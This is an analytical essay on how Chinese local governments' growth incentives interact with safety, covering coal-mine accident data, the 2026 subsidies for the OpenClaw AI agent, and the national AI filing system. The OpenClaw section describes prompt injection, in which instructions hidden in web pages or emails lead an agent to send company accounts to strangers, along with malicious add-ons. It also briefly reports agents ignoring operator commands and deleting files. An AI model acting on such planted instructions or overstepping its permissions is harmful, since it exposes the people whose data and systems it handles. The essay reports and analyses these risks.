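Adding teams tends to shrink the leading team's advantage. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead over the second-best is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger can also increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

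A city government can raise a team's capability with money and computing power, and the effect on safety depends on which team it supports. In the example, a subsidy that raises the runner-up's capability by 0.15 cuts safety from 0.5 to 0.25, while the same subsidy to the leader raises safety to 0.75. If rival cities help both teams equally, the lead and the level of safety stay the same, though both teams may finish sooner. Helping a team that remains far behind doesn't affect safety, which depends only on the gap between the top two. Most Chinese cities with AI funds are probably helping such teams, since Hangzhou and Beijing produce 85% of the country's landmark models.

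Governments may also have different priorities from developers. In the model, fear of a disaster restrains every team because all of them would suffer from it. A mayor who expects to leave for a higher post in three years may feel less restraint. If the city owns shares in a developer and has publicly tied its reputation to the company's success, the mayor may also press the developer harder not to lose.

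But a government, unlike a team, can set a minimum level of safety for every developer in its territory. If only one city did this, it would slow its own companies but not their rivals elsewhere. A national minimum would avoid that problem within a country, though not between countries.

According to EA Forum's *AI race*, the model applies to any technology where the first team to develop it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can move faster by relaxing precautions. Several companies now sell AI systems of similar quality, so the model describes today's market poorly. It may fit better if one developer's lead becomes decisive. *AI race* also warns that a race between national governments could make war between great powers more likely. Rivalry between Chinese cities does not by itself create that danger.

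### Coal mines under provincial control

Workplace accidents in China provide better evidence of what officials do when growth and safety conflict. In March 1998, the central government handed control of the country's main state coal mines to the provinces, hoping to make the mines profitable. Provincial governments began collecting the mines' taxes and supervising their safety. A new national agency took over safety supervision in February 2001.

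Jia and Nie (2011) argue in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* that this arrangement encouraged corrupt bargains. A mine can save money by using dangerous methods if local officials ignore them. Officials are more willing to do so when their government keeps more of the revenue, and less willing when an accident is likely to become public. In 2001, officials in one Guangxi county helped a mine owner hide a flood that killed 81 miners. The county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes during the previous two years.

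Jia and Nie compared death rates in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. On average, about 2.5 miners died for every million tonnes of coal. The rate was higher by about half that amount while the provinces supervised the mines. That increase alone is weak evidence that provincial supervision led to more deaths, because the reform reached every province at once and something else that changed in the same years may have raised the rate.

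Jia and Nie therefore also looked at which officials supervised the mines. Each province has a vice governor responsible for industrial safety, and about 43% of the 71 vice governors in the data were natives of the province they served. Jia and Nie expected natives to have closer local ties, which would make corrupt bargains easier. During the years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces with a native vice governor. Native vice governors made no detectable difference before 1998 or after 2000.

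Higher output does not explain the higher death rates under provincial control, since provinces that produced more coal tended to have lower death rates. Hidden deaths probably don't explain them either, because provincial officials could hide deaths more easily while they supervised the mines, which would make the true increase larger than the reported one. The result also holds without an extreme figure from Zhejiang in 1998. But it rests on three years of provincial control, and the estimates for the number of accidents, as opposed to deaths, are imprecise. The journal version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), describes provincial control as "correlated with" higher death rates.

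Publicity may have helped protect miners. Death rates were lower where publishers printed more newspapers per person, but Jia and Nie call this finding very preliminary because newspaper numbers are only a rough measure of how likely the press is to expose an accident.

### Companies with friends in government

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, examined publicly traded Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals, metals and construction. Their data cover 1,475 company-years between 2008 and 2013, in which 1,332 workers died. Fisman and Wang counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice mayor of its city, or had held an equal or higher rank in provincial or central government.

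Workers at connected companies died two to three times as often as workers at other companies, after controlling for differences such as size and industry. Death rates also tended to rise when a company gained a connected executive and fall when it lost one. This makes it less likely that connected companies just did more dangerous work to begin with, though a company might hire a former mayor because it was planning risky projects.

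Inspectors seem to have left connected companies alone unless someone died. Fisman and Wang searched press reports for major safety violations at companies that had gained or lost a connection during the period. In years without deaths, they found violations in 4.6% of company-years without a connection and in none with one, though the numbers are small enough that this difference could be chance. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% with or without a connection.

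Connected companies were also more profitable, but this advantage disappeared in the year after a fatal accident. In the 30 trading days after an accident, their share prices fell by as much as 9% relative to those of other companies. Fisman and Wang suggest that companies lost their protection once workers had died. Many of the companies also lost the executives who had provided it.

From 2005, some provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred local officials from promotion if they missed their safety targets. In provinces that introduced such a rule during the study, the death rate afterwards was 86% lower at connected companies and 30% lower at other companies. This difference remains after controlling for the nationwide fall in deaths. Officials could probably improve safety most at the companies they had previously left alone.

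The same rules may have worsened pollution. Where they were in force, regulators were about 15 percentage points less likely to fine a connected company for pollution than an unconnected one. Elsewhere, there was almost no difference. Fisman and Wang suspect that companies began using their connections to evade environmental rules once safety rules became harder to evade. The evidence is suggestive, because provinces chose whether to adopt the rules and the result weakens when Fisman and Wang follow the same companies over time. Still, the multitask model would predict this pattern if superiors reward safety but give little attention to pollution.

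### Death ceilings

The "no safety, no promotion" rules grew out of a national programme that began in 2004. The safety regulator gave each province annual limits on accidental deaths, known as death ceilings, both in total and for categories such as coal mining, road traffic and fires. Leaders whose provinces exceeded a ceiling risked being denied promotion. Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012.

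*The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling. Many provinces reported totals just below the ceiling, and few reported totals just above it. If officials had only improved safety, the ratios should have spread smoothly around 1, because nobody can control accidents that precisely. In *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview for the American Economic Association, Fisman gives the example of a province with a ceiling of 1,300, which would make sure to report 1,300 deaths but not 1,301.

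Fisman and Wang found this sudden drop at the ceiling in all eight categories they examined. It was smallest for fires and for accidents that killed three or more people, which are harder to hide. The totals after nine months showed the drop only for coal, so officials apparently made most of their adjustments in the last three months of the year.

Some of these adjustments required little outright lying. A death counted as a road death only if the victim died within seven days of the accident, so officials near their ceiling had a reason to keep badly injured people alive until the eighth day. Officials could also argue that a death at an unlicensed firm was not a workplace death. The regulator issued guidance against this in 2007, but it had no legal force and the practice probably continued. Even in 2005, China's reported rate of workplace deaths was about the same as the US rate, which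 is hard to believe given how much poorer China was.

Fisman and Wang also tested whether provinces were more likely to stay within their ceilings when they gave city officials safety incentives. By June 2015, 20 of the 31 provincial-level governments had adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules. Provinces without a rule exceeded their ceilings in about 19% of cases. Adopting one lowered that chance by about 10 percentage points, or roughly half, but the estimate is imprecise and only weakly significant.

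Some of the improvement may also have been false. Among provinces that stayed below their ceilings, those with and without the rules had very similar ratios, so the rules mainly seem to have moved provinces from above the ceiling to below it. Once city officials' careers also depended on the figures, both levels of government had more reason to cooperate in producing a low count. Fisman and Wang cannot separate false reporting from real improvements in safety.

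Provinces that did better against their growth targets were less likely to exceed their death ceilings. This seems to conflict with the idea that growth comes at the expense of safety. But the association is only weakly significant, and officials who were good at managing growth figures may also have been good at managing death figures.

### When cities compete on safety

Competition between officials can also improve safety if their superiors compare their safety records. In *Race to Safety*, Shi and Xi studied 163 coal-producing cities from 2001 to 2011. When coal deaths in a province's other cities were 10% lower on average, a city's own deaths were nearly 4% lower in the same quarter.

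Shi and Xi found almost no link between nearby cities in different provinces, where one should also appear if similar geology or a shared coal market produced the pattern. Within provinces, the link was stronger between cities with similar income per head, whose leaders are more likely to compete for the same posts. It also grew stronger as national Party congresses approached, and after 2005, when the State Council set out penalties for officials in places with severe accidents.

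Sichuan, for example, still had more small mines than any other province after Shanxi had closed many of its own. Sichuan's head of workplace safety spoke of an "unfolding competition on workplace safety", and the province set safety targets for all its cities.

Deaths might still move together because a province orders all its cities to tighten inspections at once. Shi and Xi controlled for provincial trends and new provincial rules on coal safety, but these controls may miss informal orders. They also tested whether false reporting by officials could explain the pattern and concluded that it probably could not.

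### How much of the improvement was real

Official figures show that coal mining deaths fell by 98%, from 3.85 per million tonnes of coal in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, question this success. They collected 180 cases in which mine owners, often with help from others, had concealed an accident or lied about the number of deaths. These accidents killed 1,053 people.

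In 85% of the cases, someone had tried to hide the whole accident. In the other 27 cases, the mine admitted the accident but reported too few deaths, nearly always just few enough to put the accident in a less serious official class. The State Council must investigate accidents with at least 30 deaths, for example. After an explosion at the Babao mine in Jilin in 2013, the first report gave 29 deaths, although 36 miners had died.

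Local officials took part in 30 of the 180 cover-ups, including four of the five in which at least 30 people died. Owners also paid victims' families to keep quiet. One owner in Hunan offered 1.3 million yuan for each of three dead miners, but held back the last 100,000 until the secret had lasted five months. More than two-thirds of the cover-ups happened at licensed mines rather than at the illegal mines that the government was trying to close.

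Yang and colleagues could only count cover-ups that failed, so nobody knows what share of deaths remained hidden. But mines would have had to hide nearly all deaths to account for the official decline. If they reported every death in 2001 and hid half of them in 2019, the true death rate in 2019 would be 0.16, still 96% lower than in 2001. If they hid nine out of ten, it would be 79% lower. They would have had to hide 23 of every 24 deaths for the true rate to have fallen by only half.

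Most of the fall in coal mine death rates was probably real. Mines had many workers, relatives and rescuers who could reveal an accident, so concealment on that scale seems very unlikely. It is less clear how much of the fall came from officials' incentives, because the government also closed many small mines, where death rates had been almost ten times as high as at larger state mines.

The 45% fall in all accidental deaths under the ceilings is less certain. If officials reported every death in 2005, hiding 45% of deaths in 2012 would account for the whole decline. Nearly four-fifths of the deaths were on the roads, where officials could use the seven-day rule. The ceilings may well have saved lives, but probably fewer than the official figures suggest.

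### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chinese officials have some of the same motives towards AI companies as they had towards mines. They want the companies' output and tax revenue, and their superiors still appear to reward visible economic activity. City funds also own shares in AI developers and sometimes have seats on their boards, so a city's ties to a developer can be closer than its ties to a company that has hired its former mayor. An official who has spent months persuading a developer to come to the city may be reluctant to ask awkward questions about its products.

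But in many of the AI projects that cities support, growth and safety conflict little. A computing hall that stores video or stands half empty may waste money, but rushing to finish it for a mayor does not make it much more dangerous, so k in the model would be close to zero. The conflict is sharper when testing would delay a new AI model, or when a city pays organisations to adopt software whose security is in doubt, as some cities did with AI agents in 2026.

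Deaths are also much easier to count than most harms from AI. When a miner dies, there is a body, a date, an employer and usually an obvious cause. If a hospital's AI system gives slightly worse advice than a doctor would, some patients may suffer for years without anyone noticing the cause. In the AEA interview, Fisman argues that if officials can manipulate even death counts, one should worry more about outcomes that are easier to manipulate.

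A mining disaster harms people in the local official's own city, and their anger can reach the official's superiors. But an AI model developed in Hangzhou might help criminals defraud people in Chengdu or Brazil, and Hangzhou's leaders may never hear from the victims. The harm may also appear only after the responsible official has moved to another post. In both cases, an official overseeing AI gains less from safety work than one overseeing mines, even if nobody falsifies anything.

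The worst AI accidents may also be too rare for superiors to compare officials by their safety records. Coal cities had enough deaths for superiors to compare them every quarter. Suppose a careless city has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major AI accident each year and a careful city has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Over five years, the careless city has a 99.5% chance of no accident and the careful city a 99.95% chance. Superiors would almost always see two clean records, even though the careless city was ten times as dangerous.

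They could reward precautions instead, such as the number of AI systems tested or inspectors hired. But a city could test many harmless systems quickly and skip the difficult ones. In coal mining, rising deaths could eventually reveal such superficial inspections, but many harms from AI would leave no comparable record.

Weakening the reward for growth would not require anyone to measure safety. In the example with k = 0.5 and m = 1, cutting b from 2 to 1 raises safety effort from 0 to 0.67. But it also cuts growth effort by two-thirds, which a central government with ambitious growth targets may be unwilling to accept.

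## The 2026 subsidies for AI agents and the central security warnings

In March 2026, six Chinese localities offered money for using OpenClaw, a free AI agent, while central government bodies were warning about its security. Because both the subsidies and the warnings are public, the episode shows how local governments behave when promoting AI conflicts with safety.

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. Gordon (2026) explains in *'Raise a lobster'* that OpenClaw is a harness, not an AI model. The user picks an AI company's model to do the reasoning, and OpenClaw gives it instructions for breaking a goal into steps, connects it to email, calendars and other programs, and keeps a memory of earlier work. Chinese users call OpenClaw "the lobster", after its logo.

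### What OpenClaw can reach

By default, OpenClaw has the same rights as the user account that installed it, so it can open any file the user can, including the digital keys that give access to other services. *Case Study* (2026), by Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, explains that an attacker who takes over the agent gets the same access. Without the user noticing, OpenClaw may also send private files to the company that runs the model.

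Attackers can hide orders for the agent in web pages or emails it reads, without breaking into the computer. In one of IMDA's examples, one hidden instruction is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another is to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless on its own, but an agent that keeps both in memory may send a company's accounts to a stranger.

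Users can also download add-ons, called skills, from a public marketplace. A security firm found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. By late April, a vulnerability database listed more than 400 flaws in OpenClaw itself, and over ten of them could let a remote attacker easily take full control.

Running OpenClaw on a separate machine with few permissions reduces the danger but also makes it less useful. For example, it can't answer email without access to the inbox. Speed and safety therefore conflict here, which they rarely do in the case of underused data centers.

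### Six offers in a week

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, moved first. On 7 March its government published a ten-point draft for public comment, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* ("Measures to Support OpenClaw and OPC"). An OPC is a one-person company whose founder uses AI to do everything from development to marketing. Five other localities followed within a week, according to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026).

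| Locality | Published | Main offers | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | 10 million yuan in equity; 40% of the cost of an agent project, up to 2 million a year | Personal details removed from public data |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 March | 5 million yuan for robotics and automated inspection; three years' free office space | Limited access rights; no access to sensitive folders; security drills |
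| Changshu | 9 March | 6 million yuan for founders in talent programmes; 30% of the cost of factory projects, up to 1 million a year | Support for certifying the security of add-ons |
| Hefei high-tech zone | by 9 March | Vouchers for up to 10 million yuan of computing, 2 million of model use and 1 million of data | – |
| Qixia, Nanjing | by 11 March | 20% of research costs, up to 1 million yuan a project; free computing | Advice on data compliance |
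| Xiaoshan, Hangzhou | by 16 March | A fund of 50 million yuan; 100 places to live | – |

A dash means that a locality's security terms, if any, are unclear. The details come mainly from Longgang's draft, Xinhua's compilation of four drafts, the *China Securities Journal* and GMT8 Press's *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026).

The largest sums are maximums for different kinds of support. Longgang's draft offers up to 10 million yuan as an investment in return for shares, although Gordon describes the money as grants. Longgang's main subsidy for users is smaller. A company that spent 1 million yuan on an agent system could claim up to 400,000 yuan there. In Changshu it could claim up to 300,000 if the system served manufacturers, and in Wuxi 200,000 if the zone chose it as a demonstration project.

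Longgang also offered to pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device with the agent ready to use, and gave new one-person companies three months of free computing. Wuxi would cover the costs of cloud platforms that installed OpenClaw for free, up to 1 million yuan each.

Cheng finds that the packages used nearly identical tools: free installation, cheap computing and support for one-person companies. The wording also overlaps, with both Longgang and Changshu promising "OpenClaw-exclusive data service support", followed by free or cheaper access to public data. Changshu, which is in a different province, published its package two days after Longgang, so its officials may well have copied the text.

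Cheng argues that local governments are shifting from competing for companies and staff to competing over how many agents run in their territory and how much computing those agents use. The drafts only partly support this, because Longgang and Changshu both still wanted people and companies to move there. Longgang offered up to two months' free lodging to founders who registered or moved their companies there, and up to 100,000 yuan to graduates who transferred their household registration. Changshu offered 30 days of free meals, lodging and office space, and subsidised train travel to and from Shanghai.

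### The central warnings

The industry ministry had issued a security advisory by 9 March, when more than 40,000 OpenClaw installations worldwide were exposed to the internet, according to China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026). On 10 March, the national computer emergency centre issued an alert saying that improper installation and use had already caused serious security problems (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026).

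Around the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some institutions also had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies (2)* (2026). The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that the ban also covered some employees' personal phones if they were connected to the office network.

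On 11 March, the industry ministry published six "dos" and six "don'ts" for all users through its vulnerability database. The ministry told them to give the agent only the rights it needs, keep it off the open internet and require human approval before it deletes files or sends data. The ministry also warned that an agent trading on financial markets could get out of control and place orders in rapid succession.

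Another warning covered the use of OpenClaw in factories, which Wuxi and Changshu wanted to subsidise. By 12 March, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center had cautioned that the agent could ignore an operator's commands and issue wrong ones, stopping production lines or damaging equipment. It advised factories to keep OpenClaw off the networks that control machines. A factory could follow this advice and still claim a subsidy, for example by using OpenClaw to sort inspection reports on a separate computer.

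On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security added an alert that many installations let anyone connect from outside without a password by default (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The next day, Longgang went ahead with an OpenClaw conference, where engineers from the AI company Moonshot installed the software for free. Central authorities issued more guidelines on 22 March, advising individuals not to install OpenClaw on everyday work computers.

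### Whether the localities neglected security

Wuxi's draft, by contrast, required cloud platforms to limit the agent's permissions and block access to sensitive folders, two days before the ministry recommended the same precautions in its list. It also called for regular drills against simulated attacks. The security value of another term, certification that OpenClaw works with Chinese technology, is less certain. The zone justified it as a way to reduce supply-chain risk, but compatible software can still be unsafe.

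Changshu planned to support companies that certified the security of add-ons, which addresses a weakness, since hundreds of malicious add-ons were in circulation. Qixia offered companies advice on using data legally and calling outside services safely. Longgang attached no security condition to its installation subsidies.

The contrast between Wuxi and Longgang suggests that competition leaves officials some choice about safety. Wuxi could impose conditions and still compete, perhaps because the cloud platforms did most of the work and the subsidy covered some of their costs. But a zone that wants many installations has little reason to look hard for violations.

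Central bodies urged caution but also gave some encouragement. All the drafts that Baptista examines in *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* were presented as part of the national "AI Plus" campaign. According to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, a state-backed supercomputing platform also gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens for two weeks. That allowance was worth 1 yuan at the price the platform charged afterwards, so it mattered more as a signal than as a subsidy.

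The strictest central measures protected the state's own computers. Private companies and individuals received advice, and remained free to ignore it.

### Fear of seeming to lag

In *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, an official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many of these policies were simply following a trend. Her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and would soon issue its own OpenClaw policies. But she said even the province had little foundation for an AI industry and could realistically do no more than find a few more uses for AI. Officials had to keep talking about AI, she said, because "otherwise you may appear to lag behind".

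This account comes from one anonymous source, who did not mention promotion. But it fits the evidence that superiors reward officials for following central priorities. It also helps explain why localities published drafts so quickly, since a draft lets a district show superiors that it is active before it has committed any money.

The official had seen a similar rush a year earlier. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, local governments hurried to use its model to draft documents, analyse data and answer the public. Chip and server makers joined in, and machines sold with DeepSeek already installed became the most popular format, according to weijinresearch's *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw*. Longgang's subsidy for lobster boxes repeats this idea. By March 2026, the official's own government mostly used ByteDance's Doubao, and talk of DeepSeek had died down.

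Some of the DeepSeek projects lasted. Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced an "AI digital employee" based on DeepSeek in 2025 and rebuilt it on a version of OpenClaw in early March 2026. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that the system checks documents for changes to health permits within minutes, which could previously take a full working day. Staff still make the decision after seeing the system's opinion. The chief scientist of the company that built it says it runs within the government's existing cloud security, though the company has an interest in saying so.

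The move from chatbots to agents made such rushes riskier. A clerk can correct mistakes in a letter drafted by a chatbot before sending it, but an agent with access to the office's email can send the letter before anyone checks it.

### What became of the subsidies

It is unclear how many of the drafts took effect or how much the localities paid. Longgang's draft was meant to run for three years, but the published text leaves the start date blank. No central body appears to have ordered a locality to withdraw its package.

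In May, three central agencies jointly issued guidelines meant to both regulate and promote AI agents, as the title of Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) indicates. The warnings therefore led to rules on how to use agents, but local governments could still subsidise them.

Local governments continued their support under a broader label. Shanghai's Lin-gang area opened registration on 29 April for a contest that gave every entrant an OpenClaw agent, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang launches global OPC AI challenge*. In June, the Dongcheng District Government in Beijing proposed paying half of one-person companies' costs for computing or AI models, up to 1 million yuan. That offer applies to AI tools in general, so it can continue even if companies stop using a particular product.

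Records of harm are poor. The entry on OpenClaw in China in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents contradicts itself. Its AI-written summary lists data leaks, hijacked systems and fraud, but its classification says that no specific harm had been reported. Gordon mentions agents that deleted emails or gave away the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, but doesn't tie these cases to China. The Taipei Times (2026) describes Chinese businesses that charged to remove OpenClaw and recover files deleted by accident. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* says a backlash from "lobster victims" helped push regulators to act.

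None of these reports links an incident to a subsidised installation. Professional installers working under Wuxi's conditions might have set up OpenClaw more safely than users would have on their own. The episode is therefore good evidence that local governments will promote a risky product despite central warnings, but weak evidence that their subsidies caused harm.

### Adoption and the frontier

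The subsidies probably had little to do with the initial boom. CFR's *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* attributes much of the drive to city governments, but the boom was under way before most of the draft subsidies appeared. By late February, Chinese models were already processing 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, which China Innovation Watch attributes to demand from OpenClaw. Tencent's installation session in Shenzhen drew a crowd, including children and retirees, in the week before most of the drafts.

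The boom also faded, and by September the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China, according to Capelouto (2026). *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* attributes the decline to the difficulty of setting up OpenClaw and the cost of tokens. Free installation and cheap computing should have reduced both obstacles. Either too few users received the help, or it was too small to keep them. A lasting increase in the use of other agents is still possible, since people who gave up OpenClaw may have switched to simpler Chinese products.

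The subsidies must have had almost no direct effect on frontier models. Steinberger had written OpenClaw before any Chinese district offered to subsidise it, just as DeepSeek had trained its model before local governments rushed to install it. Most of the money on offer was for applying existing models.

Agents could still help developers indirectly, because they use many tokens that someone has to pay for. According to China Innovation Watch, Moonshot earned more in 20 days from its Kimi K2.5 model than in all of 2025, though this was before the local drafts. Such income can support research, but MiniMax, another developer, still had revenue of only $79 million in 2025, less than a third of its $252 million research budget. More than 70% of that revenue came from abroad.

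Running more agents also takes up some of China's scarce chips, which developers might otherwise use for training.

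## What Chinese local governments do for AI safety

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public usually has to go through a provincial regulator first. Provinces and cities therefore help decide which AI services reach users, and they also subsidise the companies that make them. A few cities also fund safety research and have written safety clauses into their AI laws and plans.

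### How companies file AI services

The filing system began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts or products a user sees. Since March 2022, providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them and carry out a security assessment, as the law firm Han Kun (2026) explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("An Overview of China's AI Regulations"). Similar rules for deepfakes took effect in January 2023, and rules for generative AI followed that summer.

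The first draft of the generative AI rules required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). Chinese scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the regulator softened the text considerably within three months.

Companies apply through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). A company with its own model must "file" it, and the filing counts only once it is complete at national level. A company whose app calls on an already filed model "registers" the app with the local regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge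 in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert reports another 120 filings and 95 registrations between then and the end of April 2026.

Before filing, companies assess their own services. They largely follow a technical document that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in February 2024, according to Ng's talk *AI Policy in China* (2024). Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. In one test, according to Concordia's report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the company checks at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and at least 96% must comply. Other requirements cover where the data came from and whether the model's answers are acceptable.

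"Acceptable" has a political meaning here. Singer and Sheehan describe content control as the regulator's top concern. The human rights group HRIC (2026) cites a July report that found political requirements were increasingly part of the technical standards for generative AI.

The 2024 document also told companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but it set no tests for these dangers. Ng pointed out that regulators could add such tests to the self-assessment companies already have to do. Even then, a company could use a powerful model internally without filing it, because the rules apply to services offered to the public.

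National bodies have since begun to consider a wider range of risks. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities were building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). In September, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had flagged loss of control over AI and the use of AI in biological attacks. It is unclear whether provincial offices now check models for either risk before release.

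### When approvals count as achievements

Beijing and Shanghai both publish how many models have completed filing. The figures below come from China Daily (2025), Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) and Xinhua.

| Date | Models filed, Beijing | Apps registered, Beijing | Models filed, Shanghai |
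|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 183 | – | – |
| January 2026 | 201 | 147 | – |
| February 2026 | 216 | – | – |
| June (Shanghai) or July (Beijing) 2026 | 259 | 195 | 169 |

City leaders treat these counts as economic results. Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, told the city's legislature in January 2026 that Beijing had consistently ranked first in the country, according to Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026). An earlier white paper listed the 183 models alongside the AI industry's expected output of 450 billion yuan. The city also put its share of national filings at 30%. The share was 27% based on the national total for the end of 2025, so the city may have used an older total.

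Beijing also aimed, in its 2024 "AI Plus" plan, to have three to five foundation models and 100 excellent industry models by the end of 2025 (Wang Nan 王楠, 2026). A regulator's approvals are an obvious way to count progress towards such a target, but they are a poor measure of technical progress, because 109 of the 201 models filed by January were fine-tuned versions of models already filed.

A local regulator whose city wants to lead this ranking has a reason to approve models quickly. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two. They said the guidance had also helped 54 models complete filing and 43 products complete registration.

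The shorter wait doesn't prove that checks became weaker, because much of the original four months may have gone on incomplete paperwork, which guidance would reduce. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how many applications regulators rejected or sent back, and how often approved models later broke the rules. Neither Beijing nor Shanghai appears to publish these figures.

The national stage of the process limits how lenient a city can be with filings. Local officials also have a strong reason to be careful about political content, because a chatbot that insulted Party leaders could damage the career of whoever let it through. They have much less reason to worry that a model could help someone make a pathogen, since the 2024 document sets no test for that.

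Local regulators could more easily be lenient with registrations, which they handle themselves. At the end of 2025, Beijing had about 34% of the country's registrations and 27% of its filings. Lenient checks could explain its higher share of registrations, but so could a large number of app companies in the city.

Approval can also bring in customers. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone, offers "model vouchers" worth 100 million yuan a year. They cover up to half the cost of using a model, capped at 5 million yuan, but only if the model has completed filing. This gives developers a good reason to submit to the checks, but it also makes delays more expensive, so developers are more likely to press the regulator to hurry.

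Many products evidently reach users without proper checks. According to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin, the CAC said in July 2026 that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is about ten times the number of filings and registrations completed by the end of April, though the total may include many very small apps.

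### Safety clauses in local laws and plans

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI laws in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. Shenzhen's law lets companies try out low-risk products that have no Chinese standard yet, if the products meet advanced international standards. It also calls for an AI ethics committee. Shanghai's law requires officials to keep a list of high-risk products and review whether they comply with the rules. For other products, it relies on disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. It also lets city departments list minor violations that they will not punish.

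Local governments have also written plans for more advanced AI. By 2024, Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on artificial general intelligence or large models, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. *The State of AI Safety in China* finds that these policies mainly aim to speed up development. Some also call for safety testing, early warning of risks, supervision before release or work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). These provisions may lead to research grants or testing centres, but they may also not be carried out.

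Cities have limited room to go further on their own, because national law overrides local rules. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, says that local governments mostly adapt national rules rather than propose new ones. Local safety rules could still influence national policy. Ng mentions a senior official of the national legislature who seemed to prefer local trials and flexible use of existing rules to passing a national AI law immediately. If a city developed a good test for dangerous abilities, other governments might therefore adopt it.

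The newest local draft laws do not suggest that cities are competing to write such tests. In July 2026, Hangzhou and Xiamen both published draft AI regulations for comment, and both drafts are labeled as regulations to promote the industry. In the same month, the central planning agency said it would speed up work on a national AI law. That law, if passed, may settle many questions that cities could otherwise have explored.

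### Safety research in Shanghai and Beijing

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a city-backed research institute, tests for many of the dangers that the filing process leaves out. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested recent models for abilities such as deceiving people, copying themselves and helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

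AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory's tests covered similar risks and used similar methods to American and British evaluations. The laboratory used testing software from the British government's AI safety institute. But Chinese developers do not have to pass these tests before releasing a model. The laboratory also develops its own models, so the city's funding for it does not go only to safety.

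The laboratory's work could still change what regulators check. *AI Safety in China #26*, another issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a national standards group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The standards committee's priorities for the year include the safety of AI agents, which several cities were subsidising that month despite security warnings from central authorities.

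Beijing has an Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which began work in 2024 under the researcher Zeng Yi. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* mentions the launch of another safety hub in the city in July 2026. It is unclear how much the city government spends on either.

Individual experts did more than rivalry between cities to bring about the national safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of scientists who became concerned about AI in the late 2010s. The association's leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. AI Frontiers describes the association's resources as limited.

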